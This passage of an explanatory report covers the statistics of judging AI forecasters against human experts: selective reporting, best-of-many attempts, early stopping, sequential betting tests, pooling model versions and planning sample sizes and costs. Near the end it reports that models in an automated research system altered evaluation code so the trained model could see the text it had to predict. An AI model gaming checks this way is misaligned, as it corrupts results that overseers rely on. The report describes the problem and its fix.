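No results from that round appear to have come out by early December. On 19 November, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, whose author had spoken to people at the Institute, still cited ForecastBench as evidence that AI equals or beats top human forecasters. If current systems and superforecasters answer the same questions, a new round would remove the need to extrapolate, but it may still be too small to settle the dispute. If it has 90 market questions again, it will reliably detect only gaps of about 0.019 or more on those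 questions, assuming the gap between AI and superforecasters varies from question to question about as much as the superforecasters' lead over the market did in 2024.

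## Selective reporting, many attempts and early stopping

An AI's score of 64% on 45 research questions may reflect real skill, but it may also be the best of twenty attempts or the result of removing unfavorable questions. The published figure looks the same in each case, so readers need to know how the AI and the questions were chosen.

### How a record loses its misses

The simplest form of selective reporting is to publish successes and leave out failures. Suppose an AI is right on 55% of two-way questions, and its developers publish every right answer but only half of the wrong ones. The published accuracy is 0.55/(0.55 + 0.225), or 71%. This can happen without dishonesty, because people remember a striking prediction that came true and forget the rest. If the developers give an outsider a dated list of every question and answer before the outcomes are known, readers can count how many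 results were left out.

When an outcome is unclear, a resolver who knows the AI's forecast is more likely to decide that the question didn't resolve if the forecast seems to have missed. Suppose an AI is right on 110 of 200 questions, and the resolver drops 20 as unclear, of which 4 were hits and 16 were misses. The AI's accuracy rises from 55% to 59%. The developers should report how many questions they dropped and what the score would be if all of them counted as misses (53%) or as hits (63%). They can avoid this bias by having someone who hasn't seen the forecasts resolve the questions.

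Letting the AI abstain also raises its accuracy. An AI that is right on 80% of one hundred questions and 50% of another hundred scores 65% overall, but 80% if it declines the second hundred. An expert who answers all two hundred and scores 70% then looks worse than the AI. Knowing when not to answer is a useful skill, so the remedy is to report both the share of questions answered and a score on all questions, with each refusal counted as a forecast of 50%. According to Dominus, ForecastBench fills in missing forecasts this way and lists only models that answered at least 95% of the questions.

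Counting only the questions that have resolved so far favours forecasters who expect things to happen. Suppose there are 100 questions of the form "will another team replicate this result within a year?", and 30 of the results replicate, at an even pace through the year. After six months 15 questions have resolved, all of them yes, because a question can resolve no only at the deadline. A forecaster who said 90% every time has a Brier score of 0.01, and one who said 30% every time has 0.49. By the end of the year their scores are 0.57 and 0.21. Scoring all questions with the same deadline together, after that deadline has passed, removes this bias.

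Questions that resolve quickly can also differ in kind from those that take longer. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) argues that the questions resolved by then leaned towards short-term topics with plenty of data, which suit AI, while the ones requiring more judgment were still open. A record should therefore state how many questions are open and when they are due.

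The choice of comparison group can make a record look better than it is, even when the record includes every answer. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of analyses by Metaculus, reports that a bot built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro placed 37th of 551 entrants in the summer 2025 Metaculus Cup, in the top 7%. But only 51 entrants had answered more than three-quarters of the questions, and the bot also placed 37th among them.

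Some selection is legitimate. Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, allow a comparison to cover only questions that meet some condition, provided the condition was known when the forecasts were made. For example, they compare two methods of forecasting heavy rain only on days when at least one method put the chance at 50% or more. Similarly, a laboratory could count only the questions on which the AI and the expert differ by at least 20 points. It could not count only the questions where the experiment "worked", because nobody knew that when the forecasts were made. The AI may also abstain from some questions, but the result then applies only to the kinds of questions it chooses to answer.

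### The best of twenty guessers

If twenty systems guess at random on 45 two-way questions, they average 50%, but the best of them scores about 64%. Each score has a standard error of 7.5 points, and the highest of twenty independent scores is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean. In general, if all the systems have true accuracy p, the expected top score is about

p + c × √(p(1 − p)/n)

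where c is 1.16 for five systems, 1.87 for twenty and 2.51 for a hundred.

| Systems guessing | Top score on 45 questions | On 200 questions | On 1,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 59% | 54% | 52% |
| 20 | 64% | 57% | 53% |
| 100 | 69% | 59% | 54% |

If twenty systems guess independently at random on 45 yes-or-no questions, there is about a 30% chance that at least one gets 30 or more right. For a single system chosen in advance, that score would be significantly better than guessing.

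The system that Wen and colleagues compared with experts also scored 64% on 45 pairs. They had a test set of 1,585 pairs to support that result. Without it, a reader would need to know how many systems the researchers had tried.

The inflation is smaller when the attempts are similar, as when one model answers under twenty different prompts. If the scores have a correlation of 0.5, the best of twenty guessers scores about 60% instead of 64%. Developers should therefore disclose every model, prompt and setting they tried, and how similar the attempts were.

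Choices made during the analysis count as attempts too. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes a claim that a language model had beaten the human crowd on 177 Metaculus questions. The model's original Brier score was 0.0999, worse than the crowd's 0.0952. It improved to 0.0934, ahead of the crowd, only after its developers recalibrated the model's probabilities but not the crowd's. The result did not hold on a different set of questions.

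Private testing hides the number of attempts. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examines Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that ranks chatbots by how often people prefer their answers. The Arena let a few companies test several models privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. In a simulation, picking the best of ten variants added about 100 points to the top score. On the Arena's scale, a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of their comparisons. The researchers also submitted variants to the real Arena and found that a company could raise its published score this way even when the variants were identical.

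### Correcting for the number of attempts

The *Bonferroni correction* divides the significance level by the number of tests. With twenty systems, each must pass at 0.25% instead of 5%, which keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less. On the 45 questions, a system would then need at least 33 right answers instead of 30.

This correction adds fewer questions than people might expect. For 80% power, the multiplier in the planning formula rises from 7.85 to 14.9, so detecting a 10-point gap when exactly one side is right on 40% of questions takes 598 questions instead of 314. Correcting for 527 tests raises the multiplier only to 22.5, less than three times the uncorrected value.

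A *false-discovery correction* is more lenient. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the results declared significant, rather than the chance of any false alarm. The usual method, which Yoav Benjamini and Yosef Hochberg published in 1995, compares the k-th smallest p-value with 0.05 × k/m, for m tests and a 5% limit. The tester finds the largest k for which the p-value is at or below its threshold, then declares the results with the k smallest p-values significant.

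Suppose the four smallest p-values among twenty systems are 0.001, 0.004, 0.007 and 0.009, and the rest are above 0.05. The thresholds for the first four are 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075 and 0.01, so all four pass. Under Bonferroni, only the first would pass.

A laboratory drawing up a shortlist for further testing can use the lenient method, because a few false discoveries are acceptable at that stage. If it is about to rely on a single system, it needs the stricter method or a new test. Scoring the winner on new questions removes the need for a correction, as it does when choosing the best expert, and takes 314 questions in the example.

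### Aldous's tournament

With hundreds of entrants, the winner may not be among the most accurate. Aldous simulated tournaments with 300 entrants and 100 questions, in which the entrants' typical errors were spread evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points. The winner most often ranked around 100th in accuracy, and the most accurate entrants never won.

This happens because the best forecasters all give nearly the true probabilities, so they get nearly the same score and effectively count as one entrant. Entrants with larger errors do worse on average, but their scores vary more, and there are many of them. A few will be lucky enough that most of their errors are in the direction of what actually happened.

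Aldous illustrates this with a tournament of 100 questions in which every true probability is 50%. Each entrant's score is the sum of their Brier scores, so a perfect forecaster always scores 25. An entrant with typical error d randomly forecasts either 50% + d or 50% − d on each question, and scores 25 + 100d² on average, with a standard deviation of 10d. With 300 such entrants, the winning score is typically about 23.5.

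| Typical error | Rank in accuracy | Average score | Standard deviation | Chance of scoring 23.5 or lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1st | 25.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | about 50th | 25.3 | 0.5 | 0.02% |
| 0.12 | about 120th | 26.4 | 1.2 | 0.6% |
| 0.20 | about 200th | 29.0 | 2.0 | 0.3% |
| 0.30 | 300th | 34.0 | 3.0 | 0.02% |

The perfect forecaster can win this tournament only if everyone else is unlucky. An entrant of middling accuracy has the best chance, because its errors are large enough for luck to help but not so large that its average score is too poor for luck to make up for.

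The result depends on the best entrants being almost perfect. When Aldous raised everyone's error to a range of 15 to 45 points, more accurate entrants were more likely to win, as common sense suggests. Even then, the winners and the top ten finishers were less concentrated among the very best entrants than he thought people would guess.

Aldous also doubts his assumptions that entrants have no general tendency to forecast too high or too low and that their errors are independent. He considers the second a more serious problem, because real forecasters share many of their errors. Superforecasters, whom researchers picked for their high finishes, stayed accurate in later seasons, which is some evidence against the paradox. Aldous thinks the assumption behind picking people this way still deserves scrutiny.

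Language models trained on similar text probably share even more of their errors than people do, so the effect is probably weaker on an AI leaderboard. The top entry will usually be a reasonable forecaster, but its published score overstates its skill. In the table's example, a winner with a typical error of 0.12 has a Brier score of 0.235 in the tournament and can expect about 0.264 on the next 100 questions. The 0.235 would make the winner look better than a perfect forecaster. It is safer to compare the top ten or so entries again on new questions.

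High placings by AIs in open contests, such as the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, need the same caution. While that contest was under way, Telling the Future called such results closer to exhibition matches than to stringent head-to-head tests. In earlier Cups, top bots had finished both above and below top human forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* attributes this to small samples and the number of comparisons.

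### Testing 527 entries at once

Dominus's August 2026 analysis of ForecastBench shows how much a correction can change the results. It covers 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions each. Dominus tested whether each entry was more or less accurate than the market price on the day forecasts were due, and resampled each entry's questions 2,000 times to get a 95% interval for the difference.

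For 437 entries, the whole interval indicated worse performance than the market. For two, the whole interval indicated better performance: the system from Cassi AI (p = 0.004) and the superforecasters' median forecast (p = 0.017). An entry that performs exactly as well as the market has a 2.5% chance of getting such a favorable interval by luck. The 90 entries that were not clearly worse than the market would therefore produce about 2.2 such intervals even if none had any advantage.

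After a Benjamini–Hochberg correction, no entry beat the market and 442 did worse. That is five more than without the correction, because the many low p-values raise the method's threshold to about 4%, above the uncorrected test's 2.5%. Dominus writes that a Bonferroni correction can't be assessed, because its threshold is 0.000095 and 2,000 redraws can't produce a p-value below 0.0005. The two leaders would clearly fail it anyway, since their p-values are far above the threshold.

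Failing the correction doesn't show that the two have no advantage. The superforecasters' lead over the market was 0.017 on 57 questions, and it would have needed to be about 0.032 to pass a Bonferroni correction for 527 tests.

Dominus nevertheless interprets these two results without correcting for multiple tests, because other people had named both entries before the analysis. The Forecasting Research Institute named Cassi in its July statement, and Good Judgment named the superforecasters in its reply. This reason is good in principle, because if someone picks an entry without knowing its results, the other 525 tests are irrelevant to it.

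For Cassi, the reason is weak. The Forecasting Research Institute named Cassi because it topped the same leaderboard, and would have named another system if that one had come top. Dominus's data run to 11 August, less than four weeks after the Institute's July statement, so they presumably include much of the evidence behind that choice. If none of the 90 contenders had any advantage and their luck was independent, the best of them would have a p-value of 0.004 or lower about 30% of the time. The figure would be somewhat lower if the entries resembled each other, as several submissions from one company would. A clean test would count only questions that Cassi forecast after the statement.

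Selective reporting is less of a concern for the superforecasters. ForecastBench chose them as its human comparison in 2024, before there were any scores, and Good Judgment, which sells their forecasts, would have defended them whatever they scored. Their p-value can therefore be taken at face value, as moderate evidence that they added information to the market's forecast.

Many attempts also make it more likely that an AI system will by luck beat the superforecasters' score, which hasn't changed since 2024. One respondent to a survey that Good Judgment describes wrote that "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance". Cassi's adjusted market score has a standard error of about 0.009. A system with the same standard error whose true score was 0.01 worse than the superforecasters' would beat their score about 13% of the time. If ten such systems entered and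 their errors were independent, at least one would beat it about three quarters of the time.

### Checking before the record is complete

ForecastBench updates its leaderboard every night, so anyone can watch for when a system overtakes the humans. Similarly, a laboratory may test its growing record for significance every month and announce the first significant result. Each check is another chance for a false alarm. The table shows how often a 5% test gives at least one false alarm when the checks are evenly spaced and the two sides are equally good.

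| Looks | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 50 | 32% |

Ten independent tests would give at least one false alarm 40% of the time. The figure here is 19% because each look includes all the earlier questions. With no limit on the number of looks, a false alarm is eventually certain.

Henzi and Ziegel simulated early stopping with probability forecasts. A standard one-sided test on 600 questions gave false alarms 12% of the time when the tester could also stop after 150, 300 or 450, and up to 15% with more chances to stop. They suspect the problem is common, partly because it can happen without anyone planning it. Researchers often try a method on a small part of the data first and continue only if the results look promising.

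Stopping early also exaggerates the size of the lead. If exactly one side is right on 40% of questions, a lead must be at least 23 points to be significant after 30 questions, but only about 7 points after 300. An AI with a true lead of 5 points that reaches significance after 30 questions will therefore have a recorded lead of at least 23 points.

Readers can detect early stopping if a tester discloses the planned number of questions, with a date showing that the plan came first. A tester can also plan to check the results ten times along the way. In 1977 the statistician Stuart Pocock calculated that a significance threshold of about 1.06% at each of ten evenly spaced checks keeps the overall false alarm rate at 5%. For 80% power, the largest number of questions the test might need is then about 30% higher than with a single check at the end.

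### Betting against a claim

Pocock's method requires the tester to fix the number of looks in advance. Other tests allow any number of looks, and a bet shows why they work.

Suppose someone claims that an expert is at least as good as an AI, and a sceptic starts with $1 to bet against the claim. Before each question is resolved, the sceptic bets a quarter of the money at even odds that the AI will be right and the expert wrong. If both are right or both are wrong, the bet is cancelled. Otherwise, the money grows by 25% if the AI is right and shrinks by 25% if the expert is right.

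If the claim is true, these bets are at best fair, so the sceptic will have at most $1 on average, whenever they stop. The chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20, because if it were higher, the sceptic could stop at $20 and have more than $1 on average. The mathematician Jean Ville proved this rule in 1939. The sceptic can therefore check their money after every question, stop if it reaches $20, and reject the claim with a false alarm rate of at most 5%.

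If the AI has a true 10-point lead and exactly one side is right on 40% of questions, the AI is right on 62.5% of those questions. The sceptic then reaches $20 within about 190 questions half the time and within about 350 questions 80% of the time. A one-sided test that checks the results only once needs 247 questions for 80% power. Betting needs about 40% more questions for the same power, but it often finishes sooner.

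A sceptic who stakes 10% each time needs about 380 questions on average, compared with about 250 for one who stakes a quarter. One who stakes half tends to lose money even though the AI is better, because the losses outweigh the wins. Since nobody knows the true lead in advance, the sceptic can split the dollar between several stake sizes and add up the results. The $20 rule still holds for the total.

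Henzi and Ziegel extend the bets to probability forecasts. Suppose the expert says 40% and the AI says 60%. The expert has the better expected Brier score if the true probability is below 50%, the midpoint of the two forecasts. A sceptic who thinks the true probability is about 55% can use a bet that multiplies the money by 0.55/0.50, or 1.1, if the answer is yes, and by 0.45/0.50, or 0.9, if it is no. A poor guess at the true probability lowers the power but keeps the false alarm rate at 5%, provided the sceptic makes the guess before the outcome.

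The same reasoning applies to real money. The Hindustan Times article on AI forecasters mentions a developer at the forecasting company Preseen who turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. That is about a 55,000-fold gain, which a trader with no advantage has at most a 1 in 55,000 chance of making at fair odds. It would be overwhelming evidence of skill if the trader had been named beforehand, but the article mentions this trader because the return was the sixth-best in Kalshi's history. If a million traders with no advantage had bet as boldly, up to 18 of them could be expected to do as well.

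### Intervals that hold at every look

Choe and Ramdas (2021), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, build intervals on the same principle. An ordinary 95% interval contains the true difference 95% of the time when it is calculated at one moment chosen in advance. Their *confidence sequence* gives an interval after each question, with a 95% chance that every interval contains the true average difference up to that question.

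Choe and Ramdas also test a more useful claim than Henzi and Ziegel do. They test whether one forecaster is at least as good as another on average, which is what someone choosing between an AI and an expert usually wants to know. Henzi and Ziegel test whether one forecaster is at least as good at *every* step. If an AI beat the expert only on Sundays and did worse on the other six days, their test would eventually reject the claim that the expert is at least as good at every step, although nobody would prefer the AI.

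The resulting intervals are wider. Under one of the formulas, if the variance is known, the interval extends at least 3.0 standard errors to each side instead of 1.96, even when the tester tunes it for the planned number of questions. Getting an interval of the usual width therefore takes about 2.4 times as many questions.

Their largest example compares the website FiveThirtyEight's forecasts for 25,165 baseball games with probabilities from betting odds. The odds' Brier score was better by between 0.0006 and 0.0027. The intervals showed a clear advantage for the odds only from about the 10,000th game, and few research records will be that long.

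Research questions take a long time to resolve, so an AI will have made many more forecasts before the first answer arrives. The sceptic can't cancel the bets on those forecasts, and before stopping must allow for the possibility that all of them lose. In Henzi and Ziegel's simulations, delayed answers reduced the power of the betting test more than that of the ordinary test.

The other difficulty is that questions can be correlated. Once the first of ten questions about one technique has resolved, the sceptic can guess the other nine. Betting on them one at a time would produce false alarms, so the sceptic should settle all ten as a single bet.

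### When the model changes before the answers arrive

The model that answered a research question may no longer be in use by the time the question resolves. A record-keeper then has to choose between a short record of the current version and a longer one that includes earlier versions.

Metaculus's comparisons of bots with professional forecasters show how pooling seasons can mislead. The top bots' team scores for the six seasons that Wilson lists were −11.3, −8.9, −17.7, −20.0, −1.3 and −0.3, where zero means equal to the professionals. The simple average is −9.9, and giving more weight to the more precise seasons changes it to about −5, but neither figure describes the bots of any season well. Pooling only the two 2026 seasons gives −1.0, with a 90% interval from about −3.6 to 1.6, slightly narrower than the interval for spring alone.

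Whether to pool depends on how much the versions differ. Suppose the current version and its predecessor have 100 resolved questions each, and each one's lead over the expert has a standard error of 6.3 points. Pooling reduces the standard error to 4.5 points but moves the estimate away from the current version's lead by half the difference between the two leads. On average, the pooled estimate is more accurate only if the leads differ by less than √2 × 6.3, or about 9 points.

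The pooled record can overstate how well the newest model forecasts, because newer models aren't always better. In the tests by Li and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 forecast worse than the older Opus 4.1. A single version's accuracy can also fall as its knowledge becomes outdated. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites a benchmark on which models' accuracy on true-or-false questions fell by 21.5% over four years as their training data aged.

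The method of Choe and Ramdas remains valid when the versions change, since it doesn't restrict how a forecaster makes its forecasts. In that case it estimates the average lead of whichever version was in use at the time. This is the right quantity for judging a policy of always using the newest model, but it may be a poor measure of the newest model itself. The average can also change direction. When Choe and Ramdas compared two statistical methods of forecasting rain in Brussels, one was ahead as early as 2012, had no clear lead from late that year until late 2015, and was clearly ahead again in 2016.

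When a new version of a model arrives, the record-keeper can make better use of old questions by putting every open one to both versions on the same day, with the same information. Those questions then count towards the new version's record as well as the old one's. Once they resolve, they also give a paired comparison of the two versions, which shows whether pooling their earlier results is reasonable. The record-keeper should set the rule for pooling before seeing those results, because trying several starting dates and keeping the one that gives the best results is another way of reporting only the best of many attempts.

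## Planning a record that is large enough

Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether an AI forecasts research results better than its experts do. It plans to score probabilities on yes-or-no questions and expects typical errors of 15 percentage points for the AI and 20 for the experts. According to the formula, it needs about 1,600 questions for 80% power. FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasters, gives a similar figure in *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* of more than 1,000 hard questions to tell a good forecaster from a great one.

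### From 1,600 questions to 7,600

The figure of 1,600 is based on three assumptions, each of which is usually false: every question is informative, the questions are independent of each other, and the laboratory runs only one test.

| Complication | Multiply by | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 1,600 |
| Both sides score the same on half the questions, because they are easy | 2 | 3,200 |
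| Questions come in groups of five, with a correlation of 0.1 | 1.4 | 4,480 |
| The laboratory tests ten versions of the AI | 1.7 | about 7,600 |

The last factor comes from the Bonferroni correction for ten tests.

Multiplying the factors may slightly overstate the total. If the easy questions are scattered at random, a group of five contains only 2.5 hard ones on average. If the correlation of 0.1 applies only to the hard questions, the factor for grouping falls from 1.4 to 1.2 and the total falls to about 6,500.

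The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the rest of the plan as it was.

| Assumption | Original value | New value | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' typical error | 0.20 | 0.18 | 20,900 |
| | | 0.25 | 2,000 |
| | | 0.30 | 900 |
| Correlation between the AI's and experts' errors | 0 | 0.5 | 4,000 |
| Share of easy questions | 50% | 0% | 3,800 |
| | | 80% | 19,000 |
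| Correlation within groups | 0.1 | 0 | 5,400 |
| | | 0.3 | 12,000 |
| Versions tested | 10 | 1 | 4,500 |
| | | 100 | 10,700 |

The number of questions needed depends most on the gap in skill. Raising the experts' typical error from 0.18 to 0.25 cuts that number by a factor of ten, and nobody knows the error before the record exists. The laboratory should therefore plan for the smallest gap that would change its decision, rather than the gap it hopes to find.

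The share of easy questions matters almost as much, and the laboratory has more control over it. Testing a hundred versions instead of ten adds only 40% to the number of questions needed, and the laboratory can avoid that increase by choosing one version on older questions and testing only that version on new ones.

It should write all this down before the first forecast. Metaculus' *Comparing forecasting track records for AI benchmarking* likewise says that platforms comparing track records should ideally commit to a consistent framework in advance.

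### Resolving only the disagreements

When the AI and an expert give nearly the same probability, the outcome hardly affects the comparison. The laboratory can run fewer experiments by collecting both forecasts first and, before anyone knows the outcomes, choosing to resolve only the questions on which the forecasts are far apart.

Suppose the AI forecasts 65% and the expert forecasts 35%. The AI's Brier score is better than the expert's by 0.30 if the answer is yes and worse by 0.30 if it is no. Each question is like a coin toss, and the test is whether the AI's side comes up more than half the time.

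| True probability of yes | AI's error | Expert's error | Questions for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 0 points | 30 points | 80 |
| 60% | 5 points | 25 points | 190 |
| 55% | 10 points | 20 points | 780 |
| 52% | 13 points | 17 points | 4,900 |

The figure of 190 applies only if the AI is much better than the expert. If two forecasters have unrelated errors of typical size a and b, the first forecaster's error accounts on average for a²/(a² + b²) of the distance between their forecasts. For the AI and experts in the plan, that share is 36%, or about 11 of the 30 points. The true probability therefore averages about 54%, and the test needs about 1,100 questions.

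Larger disagreements help more. With true probabilities near one half, the number of questions is about

n ≈ 7.85 / (k² × D²), where k = (b² − a²)/(a² + b²)

and D² is the average squared difference between the two forecasts. For the plan, k is 0.28. Over all questions D is about 0.25, which gives 1,600 as before. If the errors follow a bell curve, 23% of questions have forecasts at least 30 points apart, and D for those is about 0.43. Resolving only those questions reduces the number from 1,600 to about 530.

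Both sides must forecast about 2,300 questions to find 530 on which they disagree. Resolving only the disagreements requires fewer experiments but more forecasts, so it is worthwhile when questions are expensive to resolve.

A record that includes only disagreements doesn't show how accurate the AI or the expert is in general. If they share a mistaken belief, both could be wrong on a hundred questions that never appear in the record, and people who rely on the AI will still face such questions.

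The record also exaggerates the AI's lead. In the example, the expected gap in Brier scores is about 0.053 on the selected questions but 0.0175 on all of them. Even a well-calibrated AI will look overconfident, because an expert who strongly disagrees often knows something the AI doesn't. Different experts would also disagree with the AI about different questions, so the result is specific to the experts who took part. Resolving a random sample of the remaining questions, perhaps 100, would give a rough estimate of the AI's overall accuracy.

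### Forecasting a number

Many experiments produce a number, and reducing it to yes or no discards most of the information. Suppose a laboratory tries a set of changes to a training method, and their true effects have a standard deviation of 1 unit. The AI's forecasts of those effects have a typical error of a = 0.6 and the expert's have one of b = 0.8, the same ratio as 15 to 20. Running the same experiment twice gives slightly different results, with a standard deviation of s. If the score is the squared difference between forecast and result, and errors follow a bell curve, then

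n ≈ 7.85 × [4s²(a² + b²) + 2(a⁴ + b⁴)] / (b² − a²)²

The first term in the square brackets comes from luck in the outcome. It has the same form as in the formula for probabilities, because a yes-or-no outcome has variance s² = p(1 − p). The second term arises because each forecaster comes closer on some questions than on others.

With s = 0.5, the test needs about 210 experiments. If the record-keeper noted only whether each forecaster predicted the right direction, the AI would be right 78% of the time and the expert 75%, and the test would need about 2,000 experiments.

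Averaging several runs of each experiment reduces s. The next table uses noisier experiments, with s = 1.

| Runs per experiment | Experiments needed | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 508 | 508 |
| 2 | 308 | 617 |
| 4 | 208 | 833 |
| 10 | 148 | 1,482 |

Repeating runs leaves experts with fewer questions to answer but takes more computing in total, so it makes sense if good questions or experts' hours are scarce.

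### How close a perfect forecaster could come

Repeated runs also show how much of a forecaster's error was unavoidable, and Jaffe and Sherburn used them for this in a separate part of TasteVal. They took 1,173 experiments from 120 research attempts on four tasks and asked models to predict each experiment's score on the validation set. The models could read the experiment's description and the scores of earlier experiments in the same attempt. Jaffe and Sherburn divided each error by the average change between consecutive scores earlier in the attempt, so an error of 0.5 is half the average change.

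They compared the models with two naive rules. Predicting that each score will equal the previous one gives an average error of 0.608, and predicting the best score so far gives 0.561. To estimate the unavoidable error, they ran 24 of the experiments nine times each with new random seeds. Even a forecaster who knew each experiment's true average score would have an error of about 0.211.

By their estimate, models have closed half the gap between the last-score rule and that floor, which implies an error of about 0.41. Measured from the better of the two rules, they have closed about 43% of the gap. The true floor is probably somewhat higher, because the estimate leaves out differences in how the coding agent might implement the same description, so the models are probably closer to it than these percentages suggest. Nobody asked the human experts to make the same predictions, so this test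 can't show whether models are better than people. It also has only four tasks, and the published error bars don't account for the choice of tasks.

A forecasting score is hard to interpret without an estimate of how much of the error is noise. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had models propose 288 changes to solutions for eight machine learning competitions. Five models then predicted the new score for each change, and 269 changes produced usable results. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the right direction 82% of the time, and the outcomes explained 49% of the variation in its predictions. Each change ran only once, so nobody knows how much of the remaining 51% was noise. Many changes had almost no effect, so chance may have determined whether their scores rose or fell.

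Bansal and colleagues also report that every model underestimated the size of the changes. For Opus 5.5, predictions rose by only 0.61 units for each unit of actual change, a slope of 0.61. But a good forecaster with limited information should predict smaller changes than actually occur, just as a weather forecaster rarely predicts record temperatures. If the predictions were perfectly calibrated, this slope would equal the share of variation explained, which is 0.49 here. The reported figures imply that when Opus 5.5 predicted a change of 1 unit, the actual change averaged about 0.8, so by that measure its predictions were slightly too large.

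Opus 5.5 got the direction right on about 11 more changes than Claude Fable 5.1, which was right 78% of the time. This lead is significant only if one model was right and the other wrong on at most about 31 changes. This study has no human forecasts either.

### Giving both sides the same records

A forecaster's access to past results can matter more than its general ability. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, collected 2,653 records of experiments from nine research settings. The experiments took about 172,000 hours in total on H100 chips and ranged from training small language models to making a finished model run faster. They define a research world model as a model that predicts what a proposed change will do before anyone runs the experiment. For theirs, they used Claude Opus 5 without further training and put the past records in its prompt.

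Rank correlation measures how well the predicted ranking of the changes matched the actual one, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Across five settings, records from the same setting raised the average rank correlation from 0.51 to 0.77. In a separate test on five settings, records from other settings raised it from 0.63 to 0.73. The correlation rose in all five settings in that test, but the 95% interval for the improvement excluded zero in only three.

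Wang and colleagues then compared 13 models in one setting. The weakest model with records had a rank correlation of 0.64, slightly higher than the best model without them, at 0.62. An expert who hasn't seen the laboratory's past experiments would presumably be at a similar disadvantage. If the AI has the laboratory's logs and the experts don't, comparing their predictions may mainly measure the value of the logs.

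The study also tested whether better predictions led to better choices. The model picked three changes from each pool of 16, and Wang and colleagues measured the *regret*, the difference between the best result in the pool and the best of the three picks. In the five settings that tested transfer, records from elsewhere cut the average regret by 52%, from 0.0025 to 0.0012 bits per byte (a measure of how well a model predicts text).

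The reduction in regret is small compared with the noise between runs. When Wang and colleagues ran the unchanged starting recipe with three random seeds, its score had a standard deviation of about 0.005, roughly four times the reduction. Each record comes from one run, so the "best" change in a pool may have scored highest by chance. The averages cover 200 random divisions of the changes into pools, but every division reuses the same 71 changes per setting. The improvement in ranking is better evidence that the records help.

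### What a question costs

AI agents can now do much of the work of writing and resolving questions. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of agents that reads news articles and company forecasts, drafts questions about the coming months, and rejects vague or trivial ones. It wrote 14,073 questions and kept 1,499. Other agents looked up the answers several months later.

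An expert then checked 100 of the answers by hand, at an average of 13 minutes each, and found four errors. The system gave the wrong answer in two cases and should have cancelled the question in the other two. Bosse and colleagues estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval from 1.6% to 9.8%. If 4.9% of the answers were wrong at random, the disagreement record that needed 190 questions would need about 230.

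These questions are mostly about politics, regulation and markets. A laboratory could adapt the approach by starting from its own queue of planned experiments, but someone would have to recheck the error rate.

One of Bosse and colleagues' results remained uncertain even with 500 questions. Splitting each question into smaller ones improved a model's Brier score from 0.141 to 0.132, which they call significant in the paper's summary. But the improvement appeared in only 94.4% of random resamples, short of the usual two-sided standard. Reliably detecting a true gap of that size would take about 1,550 questions. The research on the smaller questions also took place two days later, which may have improved the score slightly.

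The table values people's time at $119 an hour, the average rate for TasteVal's experts. The computing costs are Wang and colleagues' estimates.

| Item | Time | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| One AI forecast with past records | | $0.40 |
| One expert forecast | 9 minutes | $18 |
| Checking one answer by hand | 13 minutes | $26 |
| One typical training experiment | 42 hours on an H100 chip | $127 |
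| Testing one new idea by hand | 103 hours | $12,300 |

The times for expert forecasts and new ideas come from Wen and colleagues, who paid their experts less, about $50 for roughly nine answers.

### Running the experiment instead of waiting

A laboratory can resolve some questions within hours by running the experiments itself. These include whether a new learning-rate schedule improves a small model, whether one prompting method beats another on three benchmarks, and whether a result holds up with a different random seed. Because the results don't exist yet, they can't leak.

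In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns written research ideas into code and runs hundreds of experiments in parallel. One of its two tasks is to improve the training of a small language model, with 25 minutes of training per idea. At that speed, a laboratory with enough chips could resolve hundreds of questions in a day.

But some ideas fail to run, and the failures may not be random. On the other task, 84% of the ideas from Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran when that model also wrote the code, but only 42% did when GPT-5 wrote it. If complicated ideas fail more often, the record will consist mostly of simple ones. The laboratory should decide beforehand whether a failed run counts as a "no" or cancels the question, and should report the number of failures.

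When the code does run, the choice of programmer may matter less. Bansal and colleagues had two models implement the same 66 ideas, and 58 of the ideas gave nearly the same result with both.

Automated experiments also need protection against cheating. During early development, Si and colleagues several times found models changing the code so that the trained model could see the text it was supposed to predict. A question settled by such an experiment would resolve "yes" for a method that doesn't work. The researchers then fixed the evaluation settings and made the trained model predict one token at a time in the final test.

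Short experiments don't resolve whether a result will hold for the largest models, whether other groups will adopt a method, or whether a research direction will produce useful results in three years. The laboratory has to wait or spend far more money to answer those questions. A record of 25-minute experiments therefore mainly supports relying on the AI to choose other short experiments.

### The same plan at a lower price

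The plan for 7,600 questions would take about 1,150 hours of expert time, with one expert answer per question. If every question needed a typical training experiment, resolving the questions would cost about $965,000.

The laboratory can do much better by combining these methods. It first chooses one version of the AI using questions that already have answers, such as the leaderboard pairs from Mule and colleagues. Some of those answers may have leaked, but that affects only which version the laboratory picks. It then resolves only the new questions on which the AI and the experts differ by at least 30 points. That takes 530 questions, or about 740 after multiplying by 1.4 to account for grouping.

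| | Original plan | Disagreements only |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to forecast | 7,600 | 6,400 |
| Experiments to run | 7,600 | 740 |
| Cost of expert time | $137,000 | $116,000 |
| Cost of experiments | $965,000 | $94,000 |

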